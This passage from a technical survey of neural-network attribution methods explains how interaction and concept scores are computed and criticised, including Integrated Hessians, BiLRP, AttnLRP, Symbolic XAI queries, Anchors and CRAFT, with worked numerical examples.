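That interpretation can mislead. For the earlier model f = 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the formula gives Γ₁₁ = Γ₂₂ = Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = 1/2. The pair therefore gets 1 in total, and each feature gets a main effect of 1/2, although neither has any effect without the other. For g = x₁ + x₂, the method correctly gives each feature 1 and the pair 0. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two models, but it assigns the pair only half of the interaction in f.

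A method based on second derivatives finds no interactions in a network built from ReLUs, because the network's second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. This needs no retraining and changes the output only slightly, but the explanation then describes the smoothed network.

Two sentiment models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" differently. DistilBERT, a transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions may explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation correctly.

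Integrated gradients can also be applied three or more times. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, show that the second-order case is the same as Integrated Hessians and that summing the scores over one feature always gives the scores of the next lower order. They fitted a model to 500 samples from a known formula containing the terms 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₆x₇x₈, and the third-order scores recovered both triples.

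### Models that compare two inputs

A similarity model turns two inputs into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and multiplies them: y = Σ_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x′). Every term combines something from the first input with something from the second, so pairs are the natural unit of explanation. BiLRP, proposed by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, scores each pair by

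R(i, i′) = Σ_m LRPᵢ(φ_m, x) × LRPᵢ′(φ_m, x′)

BiLRP uses ordinary LRP to explain each embedding dimension m separately for both inputs. For each pair of features, one from each input, it multiplies their scores in each dimension and adds up the products. Suppose there is only one dimension, to which two patches of the first image contribute 3 and 1, and two patches of the second contribute 2 and 0. The similarity is (3 + 1) × (2 + 0) = 8, and the four pairs of patches get 6, 0, 2 and 0.

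The formula follows from a second-order Taylor expansion at every layer. Applying that expansion directly would require a score for every pair of neurons, but the product form needs only two LRP passes per embedding dimension. If the network has no bias terms, the scores add up to the similarity. BiLRP attributed the similarity of two aeroplane photographs in VGG-16 mainly to the front parts of both planes. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses the same method and sums the scores of pixel pairs over pairs of patches, because there are too many pixel pairs to display.

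BiLRP scores only pairs of features with one feature from each input, so it doesn't score interactions within a single input. For example, if a model recognises a plane by its wing and tail together, BiLRP distributes that interaction over individual patches of the photograph before it multiplies the scores from the two inputs.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a similar method from integrated gradients. CLIP models compare an image a with a caption b by multiplying their embeddings g(a) and h(b). The derivation chooses a black image r_a and a sequence of padding tokens r_b as uninformative references, and starts from

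f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

This is the interaction from the masking methods, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two features. The authors rewrite it as a double integral over the mixed second derivative of f. Because the image encoder never sees the caption and the text encoder never sees the image, the double integral separates into a product of two single ones. Each follows a straight line from the reference to the input, as in integrated gradients. The score for image feature i and caption feature j is then

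Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ × [ Σ_m Jᵃ_mi Jᵇ_mj ] × (b − r_b)ⱼ

where Jᵃ and Jᵇ are the averages of the encoders' derivatives along the two lines. Adding these up over the internal dimensions leaves one score for each combination of image patch and word. A user can select "dog" in the caption and see which patches it matches, or select a region and see which words it matches.

The scores add up to the four-part expression, apart from numerical integration error. They add up to the similarity f(a, b) only if the other three parts are close to zero. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the image and the caption, 0.15 for the black image and the caption, 0.10 for the image and the padding, and 0.12 for the two references. The scores then add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.17, which leaves 0.13 of the similarity unexplained. The separation also fails for models whose encoders exchange information before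 the comparison.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, points out that BiLRP and the integrated version both multiply two matrices of derivatives or derivative-like scores. BiLRP computes these scores using layer rules at the actual input, while the integrated version evaluates many inputs between the reference and the actual input.

Products also occur when the variance of several models' predictions is used to measure uncertainty. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attribute this variance to pairs of features by computing the covariance of the models' ordinary explanations. If one model gives two features the scores 1 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 1, both models predict 4 and the variance is zero. The covariance matrix gives each feature 1 and the pair a total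 of −2, which shows that the models disagree about the features but the disagreement cancels out in their predictions.

### Rules for transformers

The γ rule covers layers that add up weighted inputs, but transformers also multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. In an attention layer, each token (a word or part of a word) receives a weighted average of value vectors from other tokens. The weights come from comparing the tokens and passing the results through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Normalisation layers then divide the result by its spread.

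An early adaptation in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped at the encoder layer of interest and used the relevance there to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. The remaining computation is linear, so an ordinary LRP rule applies and relevance is conserved. But the explanation then leaves out how the model computes which tokens to attend to. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations skipped the feed-forward blocks between attention layers.

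Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give relevance to the attention weights too. Their main rules are:

- A product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, which is also its Shapley value with a zero baseline. Attention weights and value vectors therefore get half each.
- A softmax input xᵢ with output sᵢ gets xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where the R on the right are the relevances of the outputs.
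- Normalisation layers pass relevance on unchanged, because a linear approximation at the actual input would lose almost all of it to a bias term.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. If two inputs of 1 produce two weights of 0.5, and the weights receive relevances of 2 and 0, the rule gives the inputs relevances of 1 and −1. These sum to 0, and the 2 units that arrived go to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input.

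Later work has mostly filled gaps. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier rules ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order, and therefore violate conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for the elementary operations that deep-learning software records, so a new type of layer doesn't need its own rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models, computing it in a single backward pass as gradient times input with modified derivatives. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to score tokens in language models that also accept inputs such as images.

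These rules alone produce heatmaps, and the equal split cannot distinguish 2·x₁·x₂ from x₁ + x₂. To score groups of tokens, a method has to nest the rules as GNN-LRP does, treating tokens as nodes and attention as connections.

### What propagation can and cannot attribute

The walks show routes through the network that masking the input cannot reveal. In a two-layer network, the walks AAB and ABB involve the same two nodes, but information moves from A to B in the second layer in AAB and in the first layer in ABB. A backward pass also gives every hidden neuron a relevance score without extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues used such scores to find neurons that affected a language model's answer. Disabling one neuron and activating others changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

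The number of layers limits the size of the groups. A walk through T layers visits at most T + 1 different nodes, so a graph network with two layers cannot produce a score for a group of four nodes. The model may still depend on four nodes jointly, because distant inputs can together determine whether a ReLU is active. The walks don't show that dependence, since the method takes the set of active neurons as fixed.

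None of these methods can be applied to closed models, and some open models lack suitable layers. SchNet, a network that predicts molecular properties, does not have the layer structure that the γ rule requires, so GNN-LRP had to use γ = 0, which removed the smoothing. State-space models, an alternative to transformers for long sequences, needed their own version, MambaLRP, which BIFOLD's *Making ML models more transparent* lists among its 2024 publications.

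Propagation also does not measure the effect of removing a feature. Consider a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 2) the ReLU is inactive, so x₁ gets all the relevance and x₂ gets none, whatever the value of γ. But setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Taylor expansion is exact here because the network is piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, so even an exact expansion can miss the effect of a removal.

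*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between LRP and leave-one-out scores in attention layers. Its first example is the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, splitting relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. The paper also compares two attention networks without softmax that compute the same function in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

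You et al. also compared LRP scores with the effect of removing single words from film reviews in the SST dataset, using the language model BERT. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older approach, which treats attention weights as constants. On IMDB, a dataset of longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, particularly in the middle and later layers.

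These correlations are not enough to show which rules are better. When the researchers removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant words slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) but worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). Removing one word is also an imperfect standard, because it can create an unusual input and counts every interaction in full for each word involved.

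### Do the scores depend on the whole network?

Another criticism is that some backward rules hardly use the upper layers, where the network makes its decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, from the top layer down, and recomputing the heatmaps. A network with random upper layers no longer recognises anything, so its heatmap should change. Plain gradient heatmaps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through each ReLU, stayed much the same after the upper layers had become random.

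In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found the same problem in several LRP rules and explained it mathematically. If every layer passes on only positive shares of relevance, the shares mix until the result no longer depends on where the relevance started. Suppose each of two neurons sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely at the first neuron is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting at the second neuron gives almost the same result after three layers. Negative shares can preserve the difference between starting points, which is why gradient times input avoids this problem.

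The γ rule lies between these cases. At γ = 0 it keeps all negative contributions, and as γ grows it approaches a rule that passes on only positive ones. A high γ therefore reduces noise but can make the explanation less sensitive to the upper layers. This tradeoff also applies to walks, because GNN-LRP uses the same shares at every step.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that the test is flawed. They show that uninformative, noise-like heatmaps easily score high on it, because any change in the heatmap raises the score. They also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so channels that were strongly active remain so and will probably contribute strongly to the randomised network's output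 too. Even a perfect explanation should then look partly the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) had already argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the original results could be due to the choice of image tasks rather than the explanation methods.

The replies argue convincingly against using the test to rank methods, because a heatmap that stays similar after randomisation may be correct, and one that changes may be noise. They do not refute the mathematical argument about positive shares, which holds without any randomisation. There is much less evidence about group scores. Janizek and colleagues report that Integrated Hessians passed the tests with randomised networks and randomised data, as expected of a method that keeps the negative parts of the derivatives.

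## How can either family attribute a prediction to a logical rule?

A heatmap cannot score a logical rule such as "the text contains 'good' and lacks 'not'", because it has no entries for combinations or absences. Schnake and colleagues' Symbolic XAI framework assigns a number to every subset of the features, then adds up the numbers for the subsets that fit the rule. Perturbation-based and propagation-based methods can both supply these numbers, and the addition is the same for either.

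### One table, filled by masks or by walks

Let μ(L) be the table's entry for the subset L. The entries add up to the model's output:

f(x) = Σ μ(L), summed over all subsets L

The entries μ(L) are the dividends for masking, and for propagation they are the total relevance of all walks that visit exactly the features in L, in any order and any number of times. For the two-node graph network described earlier, the entries are 1 for A, 2 for B and 9 for the pair.

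These walk sums are dividends too, but of a different quantity. Let R(S) be the total relevance of all walks that stay inside the set S. Each of these walks visits exactly one subset L of S, so R(S) is the sum of μ(L) over all subsets L of S. Putting R into the dividend formula in place of the masked output gives

D(S) = Σ_(T ⊆ S) (−1)^(|S| − |T|) R(T) = Σ_(L ⊆ S) μ(L) × Σ_(L ⊆ T ⊆ S) (−1)^(|S| − |T|)

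If S has m features that L lacks, the last sum equals (1 − 1)^m by the binomial theorem. This is 0 when L is smaller than S and 1 when L = S, so only the L = S term remains and D(S) = μ(S). In the two-node network, R is 1 for A, 2 for B and 12 for both, so the pair gets 12 − 1 − 2 = 9.

The two tables therefore follow the same algebra, but their values can differ. R(S) comes from a single pass through the network with the full input, whereas f(S) is the network's output when every feature outside S is masked.

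Take f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) at the input (2, 1), where the output is 1:

| Subset | Gradient times input | Masking with zero |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Near this input, the difference x₁ − x₂ is positive and the function returns it, so gradient times input shows a subtraction with no interaction. Masking recomputes the maximum for each subset. With x₁ masked, the difference is −1 and the output is 0, so x₂ has no effect alone. It lowers the output only when x₁ is present, which puts the −1 in the entry for the pair.

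Propagation misses this interaction because, as Schnake and colleagues explain, it linearises the model at the input. Setting γ to 1 in the γ rule does not help, since the single features get 4/3 and −1/3 but the pair still gets 0. The propagation table describes how the network arrived at 1 with its neurons in their current state, while the masking table describes what the network would do with less input. A rule that mentions absent features is easy to misread when the table comes from walks, because it sounds like a statement about less input.

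### Scoring a query

Schnake and colleagues call the formula that receives a score a query. Its building blocks are features, "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), which are enough to express any other logical formula. The query works as a filter q, with q(L) = 1 if the subset L satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Its relevance is

R(q) = Σ w(L) × q(L) × μ(L)

where w(L) is a weight. Occlusion weights are all 1. Shapley weights are 1/|L|, the equal share of a dividend that, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) puts it, each member of the set receives.

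The dividends for "not very good" from the earlier example give these scores:

| Query | Subsets that it selects | Occlusion weights | Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | good; not+good; very+good; all three | 1.5 | 2 |
| "not" ∧ "good" | not+good; all three | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| "good" ∧ ¬"not" | good; very+good | 4 | 3.5 |
| ¬"not" | very; good; very+good | 4 | 3.5 |

The weights reproduce familiar scores for single words, but not the interaction indices for combinations. For "good", they give 1.5, which is the drop in output when you delete the word, and 2, which is its Shapley value. The Shapley interaction index for "not" and "good" is −3.25, because it counts the pair's own dividend in full and half of the triple's, while the query with Shapley weights counts half of the pair's and a third of the triple's.

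With occlusion weights, the relevances of a query and its negation add up to the model's output, since every subset satisfies exactly one of them. For example, "good" has a relevance of 1.5 and ¬"good" has −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. Under masking, the relevance of ¬"not" is 4, the model's output when "not" is removed.

Under propagation, ¬"not" instead collects the relevance that never passed through "not", although "not" was still in the text and may have influenced which neurons were active. In the example with the maximum, ¬x₁ has a relevance of −1 under gradient times input and 0 under masking, which matches the model's output without x₁.

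### Searching for the best query

Users can write their own queries, but then they only find rules they already had in mind. Schnake and colleagues therefore also search for a query automatically, choosing the one whose filter has the highest correlation with the entries of the table. A high correlation means the query selects subsets with large positive entries and leaves out those with small or negative ones.

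The search covers subsets of at most four features. For a 20-word sentence, this reduces the number of subsets from more than a million to 6,195, but the search cannot find a rule that needs five words together.

Even a small table shows how much the result depends on which formulas the search allows. If queries for "not very good" can combine words and negated words only with "and", the best query is "good" ∧ ¬"not", whose filter has a correlation of 0.60 with the seven entries for nonempty subsets. This is a sensible account of where the positive contributions are, but the explained phrase doesn't satisfy the query because it contains "not".

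If the search may also negate a whole formula, ¬("not" ∧ "good" ∧ ¬"very") has a higher correlation, 0.81. It is true for every entry except the one of −4. Both formulas summarise the same eight model outputs, and you can't tell from the correlation which is closer to a rule that the model applies.

### Sentences, faces and a molecule

Sentences of the form "A but B" make a good test case because English speakers usually take B to be the main point. Schnake and colleagues examined 36 such sentences, and the explanations suggested that their sentiment model ignores A. They then checked this on 410 sentences by giving the model B alone. Accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a difference of one sentence (347 correct versus 346).

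The check is valuable because it tests a prediction of the explanation on further sentences, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "the model ignores A". The sentences were chosen so that B carries the correct label, so any competent classifier should do about as well with B alone. Accuracy also depends only on which side of the threshold the output falls. If A lowers a positive score from 3 to 1, the model has used A, but the accuracy stays the same. Replacing A with a clause of the opposite sentiment and recording the change in the score would have been a harder test.

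In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) argue that accuracy can mislead on sentences with two contrasting clauses. A classifier may correctly label "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" as negative because of "bad", which is in the wrong clause. They trained 40 sentiment classifiers on film reviews and tweets, some with methods meant to teach the "A but B" rule. A sentence counted as a success if the classifier labelled it correctly, the words in the decisive clause contributed more to the prediction on average than those in the other clause, and the difference was statistically significant.

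All 40 classifiers succeeded on fewer than 25% of the test sentences. A failure does not necessarily mean that the classifier used the wrong clause, because significance is hard to reach with clauses of only a few words, and a sentence can also fail because the prediction was wrong. The contributions came from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which score single words and so cannot isolate the effect of "but" on A. The classifiers were also built differently from the one that Schnake and colleagues explained, so both results can be true. Gupta and colleagues do show that a model can have good accuracy on these sentences without clear evidence that it follows the rule.

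In the opening facial-expression example, the query mouth ∧ ¬eyes had higher relevance than mouth ∧ eyes. With a masking table and occlusion weights, the relevance of mouth ∧ ¬eyes is the effect of the mouth while the eyes are hidden, and that of mouth ∧ eyes is the interaction between the two. A model that adds separate evidence from the eyes and the mouth would produce the same ranking. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the eyes separately. The relevance of eyes ∧ ¬mouth would show that.

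The third application is malondialdehyde, a small molecule in which a proton can move from one oxygen atom to another. A heatmap gives the proton one score, whichever oxygen it is close to. A query such as "proton and first oxygen, without the second oxygen" can single out one of the two bonds, so a chemist can compare the model's prediction with what is known about the reaction. As with "but", the researchers knew the rule beforehand. Such cases are useful for checking whether queries give sensible scores, but they are weaker evidence that the search can discover an unexpected rule.

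### Rules that are enough to fix the prediction

Perturbation methods can also find rules without a table of contributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a condition that is sufficient for the prediction, so that changing the rest of the input almost never changes the model's answer. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". The method keeps these two words, replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech, and checks how often the prediction remains positive. This share is the rule's precision:

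prec(A) = share of altered inputs satisfying rule A for which the model's prediction is unchanged

A rule qualifies if its precision is at least 0.95. Since nobody can run the model on every possible altered input, the method estimates precision from samples and accepts a rule once there is 95% confidence that the rule qualifies. It selects the qualifying rule with the largest coverage, the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

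The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling and spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Anchors can expose strange behaviour. When a system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked about the floor.

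An anchor and a query can differ on which words matter. In the earlier example, "not very good", suppose each word outside the rule is deleted with probability one half. The rule "good" keeps the prediction positive in three of the four cases, which is too few for an anchor. The rule "very" ∧ "good" keeps it positive in every case, so this is the anchor. Although "not" and "good" have the largest interaction, "not" is absent from the anchor because it worked against the prediction, and an anchor lists only what secures it. An anchor also doesn't reflect the size of the output, so it would be the same if the output for the full phrase were 5 instead of 0.5.

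Unlike a relevance score, an anchor rule makes clear when it applies. On held-out data from three tabular datasets, the anchors were right 93.4–99.7% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the model, but the average anchor applied to only 1.1–28.6% of the cases. Predictions near the decision boundary can need very long rules. For a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age bracket and occupation. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same new input, though Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely.

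The precision holds only for the kind of alteration used in the search. For photographs, the method pastes another image over everything outside the anchor, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the results "admittedly bizarre". *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a formal query language that supports a stricter standard, the abductive explanation. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the same class whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any value is dropped. The standard does not depend on sampling, but checking whether an explanation meets it may be infeasible. If the classifier is a logical formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and", checking that every completion of the input is classified as positive is fast, but checking that every completion is classified as negative is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

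### Adding "or"

Dividends can make a simple rule look complicated. The earlier model outputs 4 if at least one of the words "superb" and "excellent" is present. The dividends split this one rule into three terms, 4 for each word and −4 for the pair.

A line of work on AND-OR interactions includes such terms directly. In the definitions of *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), an AND interaction takes effect only if all features in its set are present, and an OR interaction takes effect if any of them is. As *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) writes it, the masked output for every set S is then

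f(S) = f(∅) + Σ_(T ⊆ S) I_AND(T) + Σ_(T ∩ S ≠ ∅) I_OR(T)

where T runs over nonempty sets. To find the terms, the method splits each masked output into two parts and computes AND interactions from one part and OR interactions from the other. The OR terms need no new theory. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) points out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of "masked" and "present" swapped, since "at least one is present" is the opposite of "all are masked".

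This formula has about twice as many terms as there are outputs to match, so countless splits reproduce the outputs exactly. The method chooses one by minimising a loss similar to that of the LASSO, a statistical technique that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so drives most of them to zero. In the example, the loss is lower for the single OR term of 4 than for the three dividends, which have a total size of 12.

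The result is a short list of terms that *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) calls a surrogate logical model. Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, it can include groups of any size. A Symbolic XAI query measures how much one formula contributed, whereas the surrogate logical model is meant to reproduce the model's output on all masks with as few terms as possible.

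### Does a fitting formula show how the model reasons?

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind Symbolic XAI, says the tests found that AI systems often learn reliable rules without being trained to follow them. Neither correlation with the table nor an exact match with the model's outputs can establish that. The derivation in *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) confirms that dividends exactly match the outputs of any predictive function, which would include a network with random weights.

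A short list of interactions is better evidence about a model because not every function has one. A function without any structure would need nearly all 32,767 nonempty subsets of a 15-token sentence. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) tested BERT on film-review sentences of this length and found that the salient interactions alone fitted the outputs well on all 32,768 masks.

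However, the method looks for the shortest list of interactions, and that list describes a cleaned version of the model. The dividend of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 masked outputs, so errors of 0.01 in each could add up to about 10. Both *Revisiting Generalization Power* and *Where We Have Arrived* therefore remove small amounts of noise from the outputs before extracting the interactions. For longer inputs, researchers usually select some of the features, and the interactions then describe only how the model combines those.

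*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) gives four properties that, in its view, guarantee a faithful explanation: the terms match the output on every mask, few of them matter, the same terms recur in other inputs, and each consistently favours the same category. For the reason just given, matching is not evidence of a rule, but recurrence is. If "not" and "good" have a strong negative interaction in hundreds of different reviews, the model has a regularity that deserves to be called a rule. A query search on one sentence can't show this, and Schnake and colleagues themselves say their framework provides a local understanding of the model.

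A rule derived from a masking table does not identify the network's mechanism, even if the rule recurs everywhere, because all networks that compute the same function have the same table. Propagation can distinguish such networks, but its table may contain no interaction even where the output clearly depends on one, as the example with the maximum shows.

The most direct evidence comes from using the rule to predict the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it, as Schnake and colleagues did with the 410 sentences. Such tests are not yet routine. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies on symbolic explanation in deep learning, found that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways, and listed measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

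## How can either family attribute a prediction to a concept?

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not what the model recognised there. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and a heatmap does not explain why. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) attributed the prediction to two concepts, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and the model had apparently mistaken the astronaut's trousers for ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

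To score a concept, a method first has to find something in the network that represents it. This can be a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. It can also be a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many channels. A propagation method then follows only the relevance that passes through the concept, while a perturbation method changes the concept's activity and reruns the rest of the network.

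### One heatmap per concept

Two years before AttnLRP, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, added a filter to LRP. Their method, CRP, treats each channel as one concept and works as follows:

1. Run LRP from the chosen output, such as "dog", down to a hidden layer, so that every channel there has a relevance.
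2. Keep the relevance of one channel, such as the one for fur, and set all the others to zero.
3. Continue LRP from that layer to the input.

Step 2 adds one factor, δ_j, to the basic LRP rule by which neuron j passes relevance to neuron i below it:

R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_j × R_j

Here z_ij / z_j is neuron i's share of the input to neuron j, and δ_j is 1 if j belongs to the selected channel and 0 otherwise. The result is a heatmap for that concept alone. In this invented example, a layer has only two channels and the image has two patches:

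| Relevance passing through | Patch A | Patch B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fur" | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "eye" | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| both (ordinary heatmap) | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The concept heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap, and because LRP conserves relevance, the values in each concept heatmap add up to the relevance of its channel. The ordinary heatmap gives patch B the higher score, but it does not show that fur contributed three times as much as the eye, or that the fur in patch A made the largest single contribution.

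Users of CRP still need to know what a channel stands for. The usual way to show them is to display the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead display the images in which the channel received the most relevance for a given class. They illustrate the difference with four channels of a VGG-16 network that would seem redundant from their activations alone, because all four respond to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

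Selecting channels in several layers at once isolates a route through the network, much like a walk in GNN-LRP. For a picture of a bee-eater, this method traced a channel for "animal on branch" back to channels in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Each concept heatmap takes one backward pass.

A concept's relevance, like other propagation scores, does not measure how the prediction would change without the concept. In a photograph of a safe, several channels that respond to written characters had detected a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero one after another and recorded the model's confidence. The watermark had helped the prediction but was not decisive, because the model also recognised the safe by other features. One of the channels detected similar watermarks on mops and can openers, but it was also useful for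 detecting spiders' webs and a puma's whiskers. Deleting this channel to stop the model from relying on watermarks could therefore harm correct predictions on other images.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Perturbation methods divide the network at a hidden layer into a lower part g, which computes the activations, and an upper part h, which turns them into the output. They change the activations and rerun only h.

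An early method called TCAV needed people to collect example images for every concept. CRAFT finds the concepts itself. Fel and colleagues gather all the images that the model assigns to a class, including the wrong ones, cut crops from them and record the activations of each crop in a table A. They then approximate the table by a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

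Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strength of each concept in one crop. Because entries cannot be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. For "chain saw", the method found directions that seem to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs h. The score of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

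Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only concept i varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary)

This score includes interactions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the earlier models f = 2·x₁·x₂ and g = x₁ + x₂ are the amounts of two concepts, both equal to 1. Each concept then has an index of 1/2 in g and 4/7 in f. The indices in f add up to 8/7 because each concept's index includes the whole interaction. A total above 1 shows that some concepts interact, but not which ones if there are more than two. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the output can score as high as one that raises it.

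Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The output fell faster when Sobol indices determined the order than when TCAV's gradient-based scores did. To show where a concept is in the image, CRAFT passes gradients backwards through the factorisation, so it also needs access to the network's internals.

The choice of layer also affects which concepts are found, because late layers merge different concepts that support the same class. If a direction is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which can split one "parachute" concept into several.

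Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, reverse the order. They first weight the activations by a propagation score for the class, then factorise them into six concepts and assume that all six matter. To test whether the concepts are sufficient, they find the most similar image crop for each concept among images that the model assigns to other classes, join the six crops into one picture and run the model on it. The model predicted "basketball" for a picture made of crops from images it had classified as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

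This worked for 71% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet50 with concepts from the last convolutional layer, but only for 30% with concepts from an earlier layer. The higher number is less surprising because ResNet50 just averages the activations over the image and applies one linear layer after its last convolutional layer, so crops with the right activations should usually give the right class. The test can also expose a bad explanation. For "Alaskan malamute", even crops from images of that class produced "Eskimo dog", and the explanation apparently described sled dogs in general. Concepts chosen to distinguish the malamute from the Siberian husky raised the malamute's probability from 0.14 to 0.50.

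### Sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary

Removing concepts one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose a model predicts "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both a boat and the sea. If an image contains all three, removing any one of them leaves the prediction unchanged, so none appears necessary.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of concepts instead. Its abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets described earlier, but made up of concepts rather than input features. Its contrastive explanations are minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. In the ship example, the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}, and the contrastive ones are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, sea}. Every contrastive set shares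 at least one concept with every abductive set, because otherwise erasing it would leave a sufficient set intact and the prediction unchanged. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together.

The concepts come from a list of 150 to 300 words. A CLIP model supplies a direction for each word, and a learned linear map translates between CLIP's activations and those of the vision model under study. The simplest of three methods for erasing a word makes the activation perpendicular to that word's direction while changing it as little as possible. The translated result then goes through the last part of the vision model.

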